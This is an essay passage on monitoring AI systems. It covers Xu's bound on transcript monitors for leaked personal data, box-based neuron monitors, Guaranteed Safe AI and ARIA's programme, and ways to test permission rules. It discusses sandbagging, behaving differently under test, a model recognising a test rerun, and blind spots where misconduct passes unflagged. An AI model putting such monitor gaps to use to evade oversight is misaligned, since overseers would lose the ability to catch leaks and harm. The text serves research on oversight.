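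### What one transcript cannot show

Sometimes even a complete transcript is not enough to detect a leak. Suppose an assistant that serves many customers tells one of them, "Your delivery address is 12 Mill Lane." If the address belongs to another customer, the assistant has leaked it. But the sentence looks normal either way, so a monitor that reads only the conversation cannot detect the leak. As with the leaks that Schneider's monitors cannot detect, one run does not show what the assistant would have said if the other customer's data had been different.

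Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well any monitor could do in such cases. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts from clean runs, and P₁ the distribution from runs with a leak. Let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of clean transcripts it approves and the share of leaks it blocks:

½[P₀(A) + (1 − P₁(A))] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

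The largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take, over all possible sets A, is the total variation distance between the two distributions, written TV. Therefore

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV.

If clean and leaking runs produce the same distribution of transcripts, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0, and no monitor, however capable, can exceed 50% balanced accuracy. If TV is 0.2, the best possible balanced accuracy is 60%. When TV is 0, a sound monitor has to block every transcript, including all the clean ones, because a leaking run could have produced any of them.

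Xu tested this with 40 kinds of personal information, each with four equally plausible values. A random draw decided which value belonged to the customer and which belonged to someone else. Nine language models acting as monitors all scored about 50%, as the theorem requires.

The models also did badly when the transcript contained enough information. In another test, the leaked value was the wrong kind, as in "your delivery address is O+", which is a blood group. A 20-line program caught every such leak, while the models' average balanced accuracy was 60.9%. When Xu told seven of the models to check whether the value was the right kind, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Better instructions made no difference when TV was 0.

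The operator can get the missing information by rerunning the same request with different data for the other customer and comparing the answers. The table shows average balanced accuracy when the original transcript alone gives no clue.

| What the monitor receives | No rule for comparing | With a rule for comparing |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| Transcripts of two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
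| The customer's true data | 68.2% | 100% |

Asking a model to imagine the second run did not help, because the model usually repeated the value it had already been shown.

Even with a real second run, the monitor needs a rule for which differences matter, because language models phrase answers differently each time. When it compared only the information the customer had asked for, it caught 99.7% of leaks in that information but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Comparing the whole answer raised the second figure to 90.4%, but the monitor then flagged 75.7% of the clean cases.

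Xu suggests that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and changing behaviour during a test have the same structure, since each is a difference between two runs. The experiments covered only leaks and sycophancy, in which a model's answer follows the asker's opinion. Xu says that sandbagging and awareness of being tested "remain analogies". A model might also recognise the second run as a test and behave well only for that run.

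### A box around normal behaviour

A transcript also leaves out any reasoning that a model does not write down. A monitor might look inside the neural network instead to get more of the relevant information.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built such a monitor for networks that classify images. For each class, such as pictures of the digit 7, they ran the network on its training images and recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a late layer. These intervals form a box. If the network classifies a new image as a 7 but the values in that layer fall outside the box for 7, the monitor raises an alarm. They usually used several smaller boxes for each class to fit the data more closely.

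In a small example with two neurons, five training inputs of one class gave these pairs of values:

(0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39).

The box is therefore [0, 0.04] for the first neuron and [0.27, 0.39] for the second. A new input that gives (0.05, 0.30) causes an alarm, but one that gives (0.04, 0.39) does not, even though those two extremes never occurred together in training.

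Boxes are the same abstraction as the intervals in a static analyser, but here they provide the opposite guarantee. An analyser's clearance rests on two inclusions:

behaviour ⊆ box ⊆ permitted.

Henzinger and colleagues put a box around the normal examples and compare new behaviour with it. All they know in advance is that

normal training data ⊆ box.

The monitor therefore never raises an alarm on the correctly classified training inputs it was built from. But harmful inputs may also fall inside the box, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that an input is safe. Henzinger and colleagues note that a point inside the box may belong to a different class.

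More training data can only enlarge the boxes, provided the data is divided among them in the same way. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, but it may also miss more unfamiliar inputs. A similar monitor for an AI agent would be certain to accept any undetected misconduct included in its normal examples. Such a monitor may still be useful for spotting unusual behaviour, but its users have to measure how much harm it catches, because calling it an "over-approximation" does not make its clearances reliable.

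### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, makes a much more ambitious proposal: to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. The proposal has three components, which are a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe within it, and a verifier that produces a proof or some other quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification.

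The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme under Dalrymple to develop this idea. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so it no longer seemed worth paying a team to train specialised ones. The programme would build better tools for formal verification instead. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says that £18 million moved to these tools. International agreement to require gatekeepers also seems less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient,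 starting with cybersecurity. One idea is a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

This change answers some of the proposal's critics and concedes something to others. The critics' main objection is that proofs apply to mathematical models, while harm happens in the physical world. To prove that no DNA sequence from a machine could ever harm anyone, researchers would need to predict how an unfamiliar virus affects a human body. They lack an accurate enough model of the body and the measurements to put into it. Better theorem provers would not solve this, because they would still need that model and those measurements.

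Defenders reply that many of the proposed guarantees were much narrower. For instance, a designer might prove that a DNA synthesizer cannot make anything on a fixed list of dangerous sequences. That requires a model of the machine and a precise test for matching sequences, but not a model of the human body. This reply holds for the listed sequences but not for a new pathogen that nobody has thought to list.

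Critics also ask how a buyer can tell that a proof describes the machine being sold, or the AI model being accessed over the internet. Ammann's plan treats this as an open problem and calls for ways to transfer proofs between organisations while keeping them linked to the systems they describe. It also says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends more on specifications and assumptions, so people will need better ways to examine them. One suggested safeguard is to check during operation whether new observations fit the model of the environment. This could reveal an omission in the model, though perhaps only after the monitor has relied on that model.

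Another objection is that in proofs about a large language model itself, interval bounds remain sound but quickly become too wide to rule out anything of interest. Intervals do not record how values are related, and the resulting errors feed into the network's later calculations. If each of 100 layers doubled the width of an interval, an initial width of one billionth would grow to about 10²¹.

More careful methods track some of the relationships, but tracking all of them takes far too much computation. This is a serious problem for certifying a large model directly. It does not affect C-Trace, FORGE, CaMeL or the alignment contracts, because they put no mathematical bounds on the model's internal calculations. They let the model propose anything, and then they control what happens to the proposal.

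Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI can take a similar approach, like that of proof-carrying code. The large model writes a small program or control system along with its proof, and only the small program acts. Critics expect that requiring this for every potentially dangerous use would make AI far less useful. How much usefulness is lost probably depends on the task. A firewall has to be a definite program anyway, so a proof adds assurance without changing the product. But replacing an assistant that answers unpredictable e-mails with a small verified program would remove most of the reason for having it.

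### Evidence for narrow properties

Narrow rules about permissions, such as "the agent may write only to this folder", have the best prospects. Such a rule has an exact meaning, and the operating system can block every other write. The designer doesn't need a model of the agent's reasoning, because bounding the agent's effects is enough.

Engineers can investigate whether the assumptions hold in a particular deployment. They can list every way the agent could change a file, including through scripts, helper agents and other programs, and show that each passes through the monitor. Outsiders can then try to get around the monitor. One success would refute the claim of complete control, but failed attempts would not prove it, as Anderson said of break-in exercises.

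The engineers can also compare the monitor's log with an independent record. For a rule about network access, equipment outside the agent's computer could make this record. If the record shows a connection that is missing from the log, either the log is unreliable or some route avoids the monitor. The engineers would need to repeat these checks whenever the agent gets a new tool.

Evidence about a monitor's usefulness has to come from real work. A study could give the same tasks to an agent with and without the monitor, and examine each task that only the unmonitored agent completes. If the monitor blocked an action that the rule permits, the task failed because the monitor was too cautious. If the rule forbids the action, the monitor correctly blocked it, and the operator should reconsider the rule. AgentDojo's 97 tasks are a start, but FORGE's results on them show how much a monitor's usefulness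 depends on the policy.

### Evidence for broad properties

For a rule such as "do no harm", the investigation has to start with what the rule means. Two groups of people could separately judge the same few hundred cases, with full information about what happened. If they often disagree, the rule doesn't define a single property that a monitor could be sound for. The disagreements over consent in C-Trace's tests suggest that much narrower rules also have this problem.

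If people do agree, researchers could next test whether the information available at the moment of decision is enough to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. They could look for pairs of cases with identical records up to that moment, only one of which ended in harm. Even one such pair rules out an exact monitor, as the blank report did for Oma's draft. If such pairs are common, a sound monitor has to refuse a lot of ordinary work. For example, two people may ask the same question about medicines, with everything else on record the same, and an accurate answer may help one of them and let the other poison someone.

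A proof about outcomes also needs a world model that there is some reason to trust. Its developers could publish its predictions before a trial and then compare them with the results, including in situations that opponents choose. If a model repeatedly gave correct limits on an electricity grid's behaviour, that would be good evidence for a guarantee about that grid, but little evidence for one about persuasion or biology. Neither the mathematical impossibility results nor the lack of such a model today settles whether one can exist for a particular system.

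Operators can use narrow rules before anyone has a theory of harm. To estimate how much the rules would help, they can collect past incidents in which agents caused harm and count how many involved an action that a reasonable permission rule would have forbidden in advance. If nearly all did, narrow rules would have prevented much of the known harm. If many involved only permitted actions, such as sending a persuasive but false message to an approved recipient, stronger proofs about permissions would not have prevented them. Operators would need error rates for those cases, or would have to stop giving agents that kind of work.
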